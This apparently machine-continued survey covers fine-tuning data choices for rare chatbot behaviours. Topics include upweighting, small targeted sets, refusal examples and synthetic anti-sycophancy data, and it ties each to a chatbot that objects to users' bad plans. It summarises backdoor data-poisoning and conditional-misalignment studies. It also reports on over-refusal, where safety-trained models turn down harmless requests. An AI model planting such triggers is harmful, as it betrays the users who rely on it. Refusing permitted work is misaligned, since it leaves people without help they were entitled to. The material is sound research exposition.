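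Security research provides the clearest evidence that the number of examples matters more than their share of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied backdoors, which are behaviours that a model shows only after a trigger phrase. They pretrained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and added the same number of manipulated documents to each training set. With 250 documents, every model learned to produce gibberish after the trigger. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens. The number of manipulated examples also mattered most in fine-tuning, even when the researchers increased the other data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

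The ordinary text in these experiments resembles the theory's neutral data. It almost never contains the trigger, so the model learns almost nothing from it about how to respond to one. Bad plans have no such trigger, and ordinary conversations contain many agreeable replies to them. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more examples. They also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened one of their backdoors, which neutral data would not do under Bayes' rule.

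An example's share of the training data matters more in studies of memorisation. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into pretraining data, repeating some of them up to 256 times. Their 8-billion-parameter models memorised a text less well from a corpus of 500 billion tokens than from one of 100 billion, even when both contained the same number of copies. Timing also mattered, whereas under Bayes' rule the order of the examples would make no difference. A smaller model forgot texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training and remembered especially well those that appeared only in the last quarter.

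A model can learn almost nothing from examples that make up too small a share of its training data. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies of 320,000 people. A model with 70 million parameters memorised almost nothing when biographies made up 25% of the mixture or less, and began to improve steadily only above 30%. At 20%, its accuracy stayed near zero even after it had processed each biography about 3,000 times.

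Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity. A small model reduces its loss most by using its capacity for web text, until biographies become common enough to be worth storing. Consistent with this, larger models needed a lower share of biographies, and models memorised more in total when some biographies were removed so that the others appeared more often. A general habit of questioning bad plans presumably needs far less capacity than facts about 320,000 people, so for a chatbot with billions of parameters, forgetting seems a more relevant worry than limited capacity.

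Adding examples *without* a behaviour can make a model show it more. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small models to name birds. When the user's name was Michael, the training answers were obsolete 19th-century bird names. With 600 such examples alone, the models adopted a 19th-century persona in at most 10% of their answers to unrelated questions from Michael. When the researchers added 20,000 examples in which users called James or Alice received current bird names, the rate for Michael rose to between 72% and 77%, but stayed low for other names.

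Neither the number of old names nor their share explains this result by itself. The number stayed at 600 while the share fell from 100% to about 3%. When the researchers used only 100 old names and kept the total the same, the rate in one of the models was just 7.7%, so number still mattered. Clarke and colleagues argue that the added examples provide contrast. If every example has both the name Michael and an old bird name, the model can link the old-fashioned answers to naming birds. The added examples rule that out and leave the name as the explanation. In Wang and colleagues' terms, the contrasting examples raise ε because they separate the target from a competitor that had fitted the data equally well. Unrelated instruction data weakened the effect.

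For confrontation, the useful contrast would be between bad plans and sound ones in otherwise similar conversations. A developer could easily create the wrong contrast by accident. If all the confrontations came from relationship advice and all the agreement from business advice, the model might learn to object only when the topic is relationships.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a harmful version of this. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes that were all harmless except the fish dishes, which contained a poisonous ingredient. The models seemed well behaved on standard test questions but gave harmful answers in contexts related to fish or the sea. These answers became more common as the share of poisonous recipes rose from 10% to 30%. The number of poisonous recipes presumably rose too, so the experiment doesn't show whether the share or the number was responsible.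 It does show that when 70% or more of the examples are good, they can confine an unwanted disposition to certain contexts without removing it.

Copying examples can't make up for having too few. In the theory, only independent examples count, and a copy adds no new evidence about when or how to confront someone. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that, with the number of passes held fixed, adding fresh examples lowered the loss on unseen data, while repeated passes eventually raised it through overfitting. Repetition also damaged other abilities. On one customer-support task, Qwen3-8B's score for following instructions fell from 0.73 after two passes through the data to 0.34 after eight. The 141 confrontations that Li and colleagues labelled would fall short of the 195 in the worked example, and training on each of them twice would add no independent examples.

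## Giving rare examples more weight

Upweighting means either multiplying the loss of the rare examples (loss weighting) or repeating them (oversampling). It takes the least work of any remedy for a rare behaviour because it needs no new data. In a model that learns its data perfectly, upweighting makes the behaviour more common by a predictable amount, but it does so everywhere, including in conversations where the behaviour is a mistake. In real networks, the effect can also fade as training continues.

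### Loss weighting and oversampling

With loss weighting, each example i gets a weight wᵢ, and training minimises

L = −(Σ wᵢ log q(responseᵢ | promptᵢ)) / Σ wᵢ

A weight of 4 counts an example's loss four times in the sum, as four copies would. Drawing the example four times as often has the same effect on average. The same model therefore minimises the loss under both weighting and more frequent sampling, and with very small training steps the two methods would take almost the same path to it.

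Actual training steps are larger. The model's parameters change after each small batch of examples. Suppose 1% of the examples are rare, the developer gives them a weight of 10, and a batch holds 32 examples. About 72% of batches contain no rare example. When one does appear among 31 ordinary examples, it carries about a quarter of the batch's total weight, so a single odd example can change the model a lot in one step. If the developer instead uses ten copies of each rare example, the copies make up 9% of the data. Only about 5% of batches then have none, and a typical batch has three. The average effect on the model is the same as with weighting, but it varies much less from batch to batch.

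Oversampling an example tenfold makes the model train on the same text ten times in each pass through the data, and the model may memorise it. Loss weighting has the same problem, since it multiplies the gradient towards the exact wording of that text.

### The effect on an ideal learner

Take all the conversations of one kind, and suppose that the adviser confronts the person in a fraction p of them. If confrontations have weight w and all other responses have weight 1, the loss of a model that confronts with probability q is proportional to

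−w p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

This is lowest where its derivative is zero, which requires wp/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q). Solving for q gives

q = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

The rule is simpler in terms of odds. The odds of confrontation are p/(1 − p) in the data and w times as high in the trained model.

Suppose advisers confront people in 20% of the conversations that warrant it and in 1% of those that don't. With w = 4, the model confronts users in 50% of the conversations that warrant it and in 3.9% of the others. If 50 of 1,000 conversations warrant confrontation, warranted confrontations rise from 10 to 25, and unwarranted ones rise from about 10 to 37. The share of confrontations that are warranted falls from about half to 40%.

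A heavier weight makes unwarranted confrontation more common. Raising the confrontation rate from 20% to 80% in cases that warrant it requires a weight of 16, and the model would then also confront 132 users who gave it no reason to. Similarly, adding refusals to the training data can cause over-refusal.

### Weighting by situation

The extra misplaced confrontations appear because the ten or so in the data received the same weight as the warranted ones. A developer can avoid this by giving extra weight only to the warranted ones, or by also deleting the misplaced ones. For an ideal learner and 1,000 conversations, the options compare as follows.

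| Treatment of the training data | Apt confrontations | Misplaced confrontations |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 10 | 10 |
| Weight 4 on all confrontations | 25 | 37 |
| Weight 16 on all confrontations | 40 | 132 |
| Weight 4 on apt confrontations only | 25 | 10 |
| Weight 4 on apt confrontations, misplaced ones deleted | 25 | 0 |

A reviewer has to judge which confrontations were appropriate, but this takes little work because only about 20 of the 1,000 responses contain a confrontation. Finding those 20 may be harder, as it was in Li and colleagues' counselling sessions.

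Upweighting every conversation that warrants confrontation, regardless of how the adviser responded, would achieve much less. The 20% of advisers who objected and the 80% who didn't would get the same extra weight, so an ideal learner would still confront users in 20% of these conversations. The weight has to depend on both the situation and the response.

This assumes that the model can tell which conversations call for confrontation. If it can't, and treats all 1,000 conversations alike, a weight of 4 on the apt confrontations makes it confront 4.8% of users. About 2 of those confrontations are apt and 46 are misplaced, which is worse than the careless weighting in the table. The developer then needs contrasting examples, which are similar conversations in which the plan is sound and the adviser agrees.

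Contrasting examples also reduce misplaced confrontation by sheer number, but this is inefficient. With a weight of 4 on all confrontations, keeping the misplaced rate at 1% would take about 2,800 conversations with sound plans on top of the original 950. A much smaller number of near misses, chosen because the model is likely to mistake them for bad plans, would probably help more.

### BehaviorLM: common behaviours first, then a small balanced set

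The smartphone data that Meng and colleagues used is so unbalanced that weights could hardly have corrected it. Watching video clips accounts for 43.6% of the recorded activities and renting a car for 0.0163%. To make the two count equally, a developer would have to weight each car rental about 2,700 times as heavily as a video clip. Their sample of 200,000 activities would contain only about 33 car rentals, so the model would learn whatever was peculiar to those 33.

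Ordinary fine-tuning on all the data gave an accuracy of 0.29 on rare activities, while fine-tuning on only the common activities gave 0.39. The Llama model scored 0.20 before any fine-tuning. GPT-4o, a general chatbot, scored 0.33 without fine-tuning on the data, so including the rare examples made the fine-tuned model less accurate than GPT-4o.

Meng and colleagues based their two-stage method, BehaviorLM, on this finding. In the first stage, the model trains only on the common activities. Each prompt lists a user's last 20 activities, with their times and places, and a set of candidates from which the model must name the next activity. The researchers also mix in ordinary conversations between people and ChatGPT, about one for every 20 phone examples, so that the model keeps its general knowledge.

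In the second stage, the model trains on a small set with equal numbers of all 37 activities. The researchers balance it by leaving out most of the common examples, so they don't need to copy the rare ones. They also choose difficult examples, keeping only those where the first-stage model mistook one common activity for another, or one rare activity for another. About 20 examples of each activity, or some 740 in all, were enough for good predictions.

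The main test used 500 examples of each activity. BehaviorLM scored 0.54 on activities that make up more than 5% of the data, 0.44 on those between 1% and 5%, and 0.39 on the rare ones. TALLRec, an earlier method that fine-tunes on all activities at once, scored 0.52, 0.36 and 0.29. In a test with activities at their natural frequencies, BehaviorLM was right 62.6% of the time and TALLRec 61.4%, so BehaviorLM did better on rare activities without doing worse on common ones.

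However, BehaviorLM's final score on rare activities, 0.391, is almost the same as the 0.39 it reached from common activities alone, so the second stage seems to have added very little. The second stage did help a model that had started badly. When the researchers replaced the first stage with ordinary fine-tuning on everything, accuracy on rare activities was about 0.35, which is 10.6% lower than with the full method but well above the 0.29 from ordinary fine-tuning alone. The small balanced set had closed more than half of the gap between ordinary fine-tuning and the full method.

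Other ablations, in which the researchers removed or changed one part of the method, suggest that results depend on the choice, amount and order of the training data. Choosing the second-stage examples without regard to difficulty lowered accuracy on rare activities by 5.6%, to about 0.37. Leaving out the ChatGPT conversations lowered it by 4.6%, but using four times as many lowered it more, to 0.36. Starting with the less common activities instead of the common ones gave worse predictions for both groups. The first two changes left accuracy slightly below the 0.39 from common activities alone, so a second stage with poorly chosen data may be worse than no second stage, though differences this small between separate experiments are weak evidence.

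BehaviorLM is only a proxy for a chatbot's dispositions, and its first stage is unlikely to help teach a chatbot to confront users. Meng and colleagues found that the model represents rare activities as similar to common ones. It places watching a sports match near watching videos, so learning about videos also teaches it something about sport. But agreeing with a user is the opposite of confronting them, so a model trained only on agreeable conversations would presumably confront users less. The second stage looks more useful for a chatbot. A developer could build a small set of examples in which half the users have bad plans and the adviser objects, and half have sound plans and the adviser agrees, concentrating on cases the model currently gets wrong.

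### How long the effect of a weight lasts

The formula for an ideal learner describes a compromise between different responses to similar conversations. The model can't give all of these responses a high probability, and the weights determine which ones matter more. A large network that trains for long enough may not need to compromise, because it can memorise which response belongs to which conversation. Once it gives every training response a probability near 1, every loss is near zero, and multiplying some of those losses by 4 makes little difference.

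Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, showed that the effect of weights can fade in this way. They trained small image classifiers on 5,000 pictures of cats and 5,000 of dogs, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many new pictures the networks labelled as dogs. After 1,000 epochs (passes through the data), the weights had no clear effect on that number. For an average test picture, 82% of the differently weighted networks chose the same label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting points. Changing the weights therefore mattered no more than changing the starting point.

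The weights still had little effect when Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the labels. The wrong labels might have stopped the networks from fitting every example, but the networks could memorise those labels too.

Their explanation draws on earlier theory about simple linear networks. When such a network can separate two classes perfectly, long training moves the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. The boundary's final position depends only on where the examples lie, so neither weighting nor copying them would change it, but removing some can. When Byrd and Lipton discarded part of one class, the trained networks favoured the other class, and weighting the examples to compensate didn't correct this. They suggest that discarding common examples may be an alternative to weighting when the training set is large enough. BehaviorLM's second stage takes a similar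 approach.

Some common training techniques, such as L2 regularisation, preserve part of a weight's effect. L2 regularisation penalises large parameters, which stops the network from becoming ever more confident about its training data. But the weight's effect then depends on the size of the penalty, so a developer who sets w = 4 can't predict the model's behaviour from the formula. Dropout, another common technique, switches off random parts of the network during training and did not preserve the effect.

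Later work mostly explains the fading rather than disputing it. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal account of how weights affect both the course of training and performance on new data. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes a result showing that, when training stops after a limited number of steps, the benefit of weights depends on how they change the distance between the examples and the decision boundary, and on how well they correct the mismatch between the training data and the data the model will face.

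Chatbot developers usually stop long before 1,000 epochs. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases. With extreme weights, its behaviour took more than 100 epochs to settle, whereas developers normally fine-tuned BERT for three or four. Weights should therefore have an effect over two or three epochs, though its size will depend on when training stops. With oversampling, the effect may fade sooner for the rare examples. If the data contains ten copies of each and training lasts three epochs, the model sees every rare example 30 times and may memorise it while still learning from the common ones.

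### Upweighting easy examples to limit forgetting

Giving rare responses more weight usually means favouring responses that the model finds improbable. Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues (2025), in *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting*, propose the reverse. They want to prevent a model from losing old abilities while it learns a new task, and they assume that the developer has no access to the original training data. Their method, FLOW, gives each example the weight

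w = exp(−ℓ/τ)

where ℓ is the example's loss before fine-tuning and τ is the median of these losses. An example that the model already predicts perfectly has a weight of 1, one with the median loss has a weight of 0.37, and one with three times the median loss has a weight of 0.05. The idea is that easy examples require only small changes to the model, so favouring them keeps it close to its starting point.

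FLOW let a model improve at mathematics while losing little of its programming ability. Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on 395,000 maths problems. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its score on a test of school mathematics from 24.5% to 63.4%, but lowered its score on a programming test from 28.4% to 16.8%. With FLOW, the programming score was 26.8%, and the maths score was only 0.8 points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning. The pattern was the same for a small Llama model.

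This method could make a rare behaviour even rarer. Suppose that agreeable replies have the median loss and confrontational ones have twice the median. FLOW then gives confrontational replies 0.37 times the weight of agreeable ones, and by the formula for an ideal learner, the rate of confrontation falls from 20% to 8.4%. The method preserves what the model already does, including any tendency to agree too readily. This is only an inference from the arithmetic, since Sanyal and colleagues did not test dispositions.

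*DRIVE*, a method that combines the two approaches, tries to protect old abilities without neglecting hard examples. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DRIVE*, give each example the score

c = −λ × (loss before fine-tuning) + (1 − λ) × (current loss)

and make its weight grow exponentially with this score. At the start of training λ is 1, so the method favours examples that were easy for the original model, as FLOW does. By the end λ is 0, and the method favours examples that the model still finds hard. A separate term adds weight to examples whose internal representations differ from the rest, and another keeps the weights from concentrating on a few examples.

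The researchers fine-tuned three language models on the same maths data. The table gives results for the largest, Llama-3.1-8B. "Other abilities" is the average score on tests of common sense, general knowledge and programming.

| Training | Other abilities (%) | Mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 58.1 | 51.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 49.5 | 76.9 |
| FLOW | 57.0 | 73.9 |
| DRIVE with λ fixed at 1 | 58.4 | 73.2 |
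| DRIVE with λ fixed at 0 | 52.2 | 79.8 |
| DRIVE with λ falling from 1 to 0 | 57.5 | 77.0 |

Favouring hard examples throughout gave the best maths score but lowered the model's score on other abilities by about six points. The falling schedule kept nearly all of those abilities and matched ordinary fine-tuning on maths. On the two smaller models, DRIVE scored slightly below ordinary fine-tuning on maths but did better on the combined average. DRIVE also took about 17% more computing time.

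In an experiment with an image classifier, Liu and colleagues tracked the 10% of training images with the highest loss before fine-tuning. Under FLOW, the average loss on these images stayed near 6.0 throughout training, so the model learned almost nothing from them. Under DRIVE, it fell to about 2.0. FLOW could similarly keep a model from learning confrontations if the model assigns them a low enough probability. But garbled or mislabelled examples also tend to have a high loss, so a method that favours hard examples may give them extra weight too.

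Hard examples don't necessarily cause forgetting. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues took the 40% of images with the highest loss in a flower-recognition dataset and divided them by whether learning from them would interfere with the model's original ability to recognise everyday objects. They combined each group with the easier images and trained a model on each mixture. The two models recognised flowers about equally well (84.9% and 83.8%). Accuracy on the original task fell from 80.1% to 38.4% with the interfering images, but only to 79.2% with the others. The interfering group was more than twice as large, which may account for some of the difference. If language models behave similarly, a developer could remove the rare confrontations that interfere with other abilities, then weight the rest heavily with little loss of those abilities. Identifying the interfering examples would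 require test data for the abilities the developer wants to keep.

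## Small sets of targeted examples: values, dialogue and refusals

A developer who has too few good examples to upweight can write new ones, which takes little work if a few dozen are enough. In experiments since 2021, between 30 and a few hundred targeted examples have changed models' behaviour considerably, though mostly by bringing out abilities that the models probably already had. In the experiments on refusals, adding examples beyond the first few hundred makes the model only slightly safer, while it refuses more and more harmless requests.

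### Eighty answers and thirty dialogues

Solaiman and Dennison (2021), in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, tried to give GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, particular values using very little text. They chose eight sensitive topics, including health, relationships and terrorism, and wrote a position on each. A professional writer then answered 80 questions in line with those positions, using 40 to 340 words for each answer. Seventy questions covered broad subjects such as history and technology, and ten addressed topics on which the model had done badly. OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021) gives the set's size as about 120 kilobytes, which is about 0.00002% of the 570 gigabytes originally used to train GPT-3.

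Human raters scored how well the models' answers to 40 new questions matched the positions, on a scale of 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written each answer. Fine-tuning raised the average score from 3.04 to 4.23 on relationships and from 2.38 to 3.58 on politics, but only from 3.26 to 3.47 on terrorism. Larger models improved more. Models fine-tuned on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia did worse than those fine-tuned on the 80 answers, so good prose alone doesn't explain the improvement.

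Of the 40 test questions, 34 had no close counterpart in the training set. Solaiman and Dennison suspect that the model drew on similar text from pretraining, and they warn that the method may work less well for cultures that this text barely covers. In one case the fine-tuned model came close to confronting the user. When asked how to correct electoral votes "so the right person wins", the original model advised doing it before the result went to Congress, while the fine-tuned model replied that no such procedure exists. But the training may also have encouraged agreement. The position on relationships treated standards as a matter of culture and personal needs, and when asked when to propose marriage, the fine-tuned model advised the user to "go for it" if they felt ready.

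In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of adding 30 multi-turn dialogues to a fine-tuning set. They first fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples, each a single prompt and response. In ten live conversations, the model's replies were surprisingly coherent, but in six of them it failed to follow the user's request within three turns. The researchers then wrote ten dialogues, adapted 20 more from Stack Exchange, and started again from the pretrained model, fine-tuning it on all 1,030 examples. The share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46.

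Thirty dialogues can hardly teach a model everything it needs to hold a conversation. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model learned this ability in pretraining and that the examples brought it out. According to their "Superficial Alignment Hypothesis", a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training teaches it which style and format to use when responding to users. The model's partial success without any dialogues supports this view, though the test covered only ten conversations with one model. In Wang and colleagues' terms, such an ability has a low prior barrier, so a few examples can be enough.

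The same paper reports weaker results for refusals. The 1,000 examples included 13 in which the assistant declined all or part of a request. The fine-tuned model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. Zhou and colleagues did not train a version without the 13 examples, so it is unclear how much they helped. Unsafe replies were more likely when the malicious intent was implicit, as it is in many harmful requests to chatbots. When a user wanted to break up a colleague's relationship, the model objected that this was unethical. When another user complained that a neighbour's dog kept waking the baby and asked what to slip into its food, the model recommended a sedating drug and explained how to give it.

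### Adding refusals to ordinary training data

Later work on mixing refusals into fine-tuning data builds on *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* by Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023). They fine-tuned three pretrained models on 20,000 general instructions and responses from the Alpaca dataset, plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples. The safety examples came from questions that people had written to provoke harmful replies. GPT-3.5 turned these questions into instructions and wrote safe responses, most of which were refusals.

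Without safety examples, a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters gave unsafe replies to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially, with no loss on tests of general ability. Models whose safety examples used questions as prompts, such as how to break into a house, complied with harmful instructions more often than models whose safety examples used instructions.

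Even the model without safety examples gave safe answers when the researchers asked for its opinion. It would reject a hateful claim when asked whether the claim was true, but argue for it when told to. The model could apparently already identify the claim as wrong, and the safety examples taught it to apply that judgement to instructions too.

Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested which of these safety examples work best. They used a classifier called WildGuard to sort the examples by whether the request was harmful and whether the response refused it. In trials with 50 examples of a single type, refusals of harmful requests reduced harm the most. The researchers' most reliable method, behaviour-aware sampling, uses only such refusals, in equal numbers from each category of harm.

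Researchers fine-tuned LLaMA 2 7B on 20,000 Alpaca examples plus 50 to 1,000 safety examples. Another model then scored the fine-tuned model's replies to 700 harmful prompts from 0 (no harm) to 4 (severe harm). In a separate test, the researchers measured how often the fine-tuned model gave unsafe replies to harmful prompts rewritten as attacks.

| Safety examples added | Harm score, random choice | Harm score, behaviour-aware | Unsafe replies, random choice (%) | Unsafe replies, behaviour-aware (%) |
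|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.37 | 2.37 | about 58 | about 58 |
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.07 | 50.7 | 46.9 |
| 100 | 1.84 | 1.59 | 38.7 | 31.4 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.19 | 27.4 | 20.4 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 14.4 | 11.9 |
| 350 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 10.5 | 9.8 |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 8.7 | 7.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 7.1 | 6.3 |

Choosing the examples helped most in sets of about 100 to 150, where it had the same effect as adding roughly 50 random examples. By 350 examples, the difference in harm scores between chosen and random sets was within the margin of error. Selection is therefore more useful to a developer who has to write each refusal by hand than to one who already has 500 decent refusals and would gain little from selecting among them.

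The paper's headline result, a 41% reduction in harmfulness, comes from a different selection method, which lowered the score to 1.39 with 100 refusals. That was a single run, and the same method scored slightly worse, at 1.44, with 150 refusals. The abstract also gives the added data as 0.05% of the training set, but 100 examples out of 20,000 is 0.5%.

### Choosing refusals that the model lacks

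Behaviour-aware sampling does not account for what the model can already do. A refusal teaches a model little if it would have refused the request anyway, so in *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) choose examples by comparing them with the model's own replies. They fine-tuned each of three chat models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B) on seven harmless tasks, including mathematics, medical questions, coding and translation. The models had already learned to refuse some harmful requests before this fine-tuning.

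This fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the data contains nothing harmful. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3 gave unsafe replies to 12.75% of the harmful prompts in one safety test, Qwen to 9.5% and Mistral to 65.5%. Fine-tuning at a low learning rate (how far each training step changes the model) still weakened Mistral's refusals considerably, and a higher rate weakened refusals much more in all three models. Developers have a reason to choose the higher rate, because it also gave better results on most of the tasks.

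DataRx first collects 100 harmful requests with refusals and 100 with harmful answers. At each of the model's L layers, it averages the internal representations of each group to find a refusal centre and a compliance centre. Any request with a response, d, then gets a refusal score:

R(d) = (1/L) Σ [cos(hₗ, refusal centreₗ) − cos(hₗ, compliance centreₗ)]

Here hₗ is the representation of d at layer l, and cos measures how closely two representations point in the same direction. DataRx calculates R for the refusal in the safety dataset and for the model's own reply to the same request. It subtracts the reply's score from the refusal's score and selects the examples with the largest differences.

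When asked about defacing Mount Rushmore, one model called the question "thought-provoking" before warning that defacing it was illegal. Its reply scored −0.10 and the dataset's plain refusal scored 0.14, a difference of 0.24 that put the example near the top of the ranking. An example about slipping an insect into someone's food ranked near the bottom because the model already refused, while the response in the "safety" dataset complied.

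Zhang and colleagues added roughly 70 to 100 safety examples, one for every 100 task examples, from one of two public safety datasets. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that led to unsafe replies, averaged over three safety tests and the seven tasks.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 20.2 | 19.1 | 78.8 |
| Task and BeaverTails, random choice | 59.2 | 50.1 | 88.3 |
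| Task and BeaverTails, DataRx | 13.7 | 12.3 | 62.4 |
| Task and Aegis, random choice | 7.5 | 13.8 | 37.8 |
| Task and Aegis, DataRx | 4.3 | 4.6 | 30.0 |

Random examples from BeaverTails did more harm than good, probably because many of its responses resemble the one about the insect. Random examples from Aegis helped all three models, and for Llama 3 and Mistral they worked better than the best examples from BeaverTails, so the choice of dataset can matter more than how examples are selected from it. With Aegis, DataRx did only slightly better than behaviour-aware sampling, which left Llama 3 at 6.0% and Qwen at 5.7%. Zhang and colleagues give no error bars for these figures.

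The effect of the same small share of refusals varied widely between tasks. Examples that DataRx chose from Aegis cut Mistral's rate of unsafe replies from 77.1% to 3.0% after training on commonsense reasoning, but only from 81.9% to 68.3% after training on coding. So a developer can't assume that 100 refusals will be enough for a new task just because they were enough for another.

### When more refusals begin to do harm

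All three teams measured over-refusal with prompts from XSTest, a collection of harmless requests that sound dangerous. Examples include questions about where to shoot a photo and how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. The over-refusal rate is the percentage of these prompts that the model refuses. This rate is much higher than it would be for ordinary requests because the prompts are deliberately misleading.

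Bianchi and colleagues trained a model on data that included 2,000 safety examples, about 9% of the total, and it wrongly refused or objected to more than half of 50 XSTest prompts. Pham and colleagues also saw over-refusal rise noticeably as they added examples, and Zhang and colleagues found that safer models generally refused more harmless prompts. The later teams used different classifiers to identify refusals, so their refusal rates can't be compared directly.

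The safety gains shrink over the same range. In Pham and colleagues' experiments, the first 250 random examples cut the rate of unsafe replies by about 44 percentage points, the next 250 by 5.7 points, and the next 500 by 1.6 points. If a chatbot received 10 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones that sound harmful, those last 500 examples would prevent 0.16 unsafe replies on average, while a one-point rise in over-refusal would add one mistaken refusal. Adding those examples may still be worthwhile if the harmful requests are dangerous enough.

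Bianchi and colleagues suspect that over-refusal arises partly because the training data contains too few harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. If every request with the word "kill" is refused, then a rule against harmful requests and a rule against the word fit the data equally well. Some of the safety examples are also mistaken refusals. In one, the response to a request to research the laws on store robberies in Kentucky warns that robbery is illegal. Removing such examples is not enough, since over-refusal also rose when Pham and colleagues used only refusals of harmful requests.

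Extra examples don't always make a model safer, either. In Zhang and colleagues' tests after mathematics training, a larger share of BeaverTails examples made the models less safe. Even with Aegis, a larger share sometimes increased unsafe replies, perhaps because the examples covered too few kinds of harm.

### From refusing to confronting

A small set of refusals seems to work best in a model that already tends to refuse. Pham and colleagues compared the pretrained Llama 3 with its chat version, using behaviour-aware sampling. Going from 50 to 100 refusals lowered the harm score by 22% in the pretrained model (from 2.00 to 1.57) and by 39% in the chat version (from 1.14 to 0.70). They did not test either model without added refusals, so part of the difference between the two models' scores may come from refusal behaviour that the chat version kept after fine-tuning.

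Mistral's results suggest that how safe a model ends up depends more on how safe it was at the start than on how readily it learns. After training on Aegis examples chosen by DataRx, the odds of an unsafe reply fell by a factor of about nine for Mistral and six for Llama 3. Mistral still gave unsafe replies 30% of the time because it had started with a much higher rate than Llama 3.

A chat model's earlier training probably makes it less likely to confront users than to refuse harmful requests. Developers train chat models to refuse, but preference training can reward agreeing with users. Ordinary fine-tuning data also contains few helpful answers to harmful requests, so little of it counteracts a few hundred refusals. It may contain many agreeable answers to bad plans, which would counteract examples of confronting users.

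A refusal is also simpler to learn than a useful objection. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the same one-sentence refusal for every harmful request, and training on examples the model had previously got wrong still made it safer than training on examples it had got right. A useful objection has to identify what is wrong with a particular plan, which may contain no alarming words. A set of confrontations therefore needs to cover more varied situations and responses than a set of refusals.

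There are still signs that models have some of the necessary judgement. Bianchi and colleagues' model rejected claims when asked for its opinion, even though it would argue for them on request. A developer could run a similar check by asking a model to assess a plan in one conversation and help carry it out in another. If the model criticises the plan when assessing it but helps without comment, a small set of examples may be enough to teach it to voice such criticism while helping. If it praises the plan both times, the developer will probably need many more examples, including some that explain what makes such plans bad.

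## Teaching a chatbot to disagree with synthetic conversations

If a model already recognises false claims, synthetic conversations can teach it to reject them even when the user believes them. But they can also teach it to hold its position when the user is right.

### Claims that are true or false whatever the user thinks

In *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2023), Wei, Huang and colleagues tested Flan-PaLM, a family of Google models with 8 to 540 billion parameters, on 2,500 absurd sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446. When the prompt gave no opinion, all but the smallest model rejected the sums nearly every time. When the user claimed to be a mathematics professor who agreed with the sum, the models tended to agree too.

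The researchers then generated training examples from a single template. A user gives a name, an age and a university, claims to be a professor with a doctorate in linguistics, states whether they agree with a claim, and asks whether the model agrees. The model has to choose between "Agree" and "Disagree". A program fills in the details at random, including the user's opinion, so the opinion carries no information about whether the claim is true. One line from a film review can produce four different examples:

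| Claim | User's opinion | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| "This movie is great" is positive sentiment | Agrees | Agree |
| "This movie is great" is positive sentiment | Disagrees | Agree |
| "This movie is great" is not positive sentiment | Agrees | Disagree |
| "This movie is great" is not positive sentiment | Disagrees | Disagree |

A model that always agrees or always disagrees with the user gets half of these right, so it has to judge the claim to do better. The template therefore supplies contrasting examples, which a set of only disagreements would lack.

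The claims come from 17 public datasets for tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review or deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. Each dataset pairs texts with labels. The program turns a pair into a true claim, or adds "not" to make a false one.

Before training each model, Wei and colleagues removed the examples whose claims it classified incorrectly. To find them, they deleted the user's opinion from 100,000 examples and tested the model on the claims alone. They reasoned that a model that can't distinguish true claims from false ones may learn to agree or disagree at random, because the correct answers follow no pattern it can detect.

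The researchers mixed five parts of this data with one part of ordinary instruction data so that the models would not forget their earlier training. They fine-tuned each model for 1,000 steps, which took about 20 minutes on 64 chips for the smallest model and six hours on 512 chips for the largest.

### What the template changed

After training, the three larger models rejected nearly all the false sums, whether or not the user believed them, even though the training data contained no mathematics. The smallest model got worse and always agreed with the false sums. Wei and colleagues suspect the smallest model was too small to judge the claims. If so, its correct answers during filtering were mostly lucky guesses, and the filter kept many claims it should have removed.

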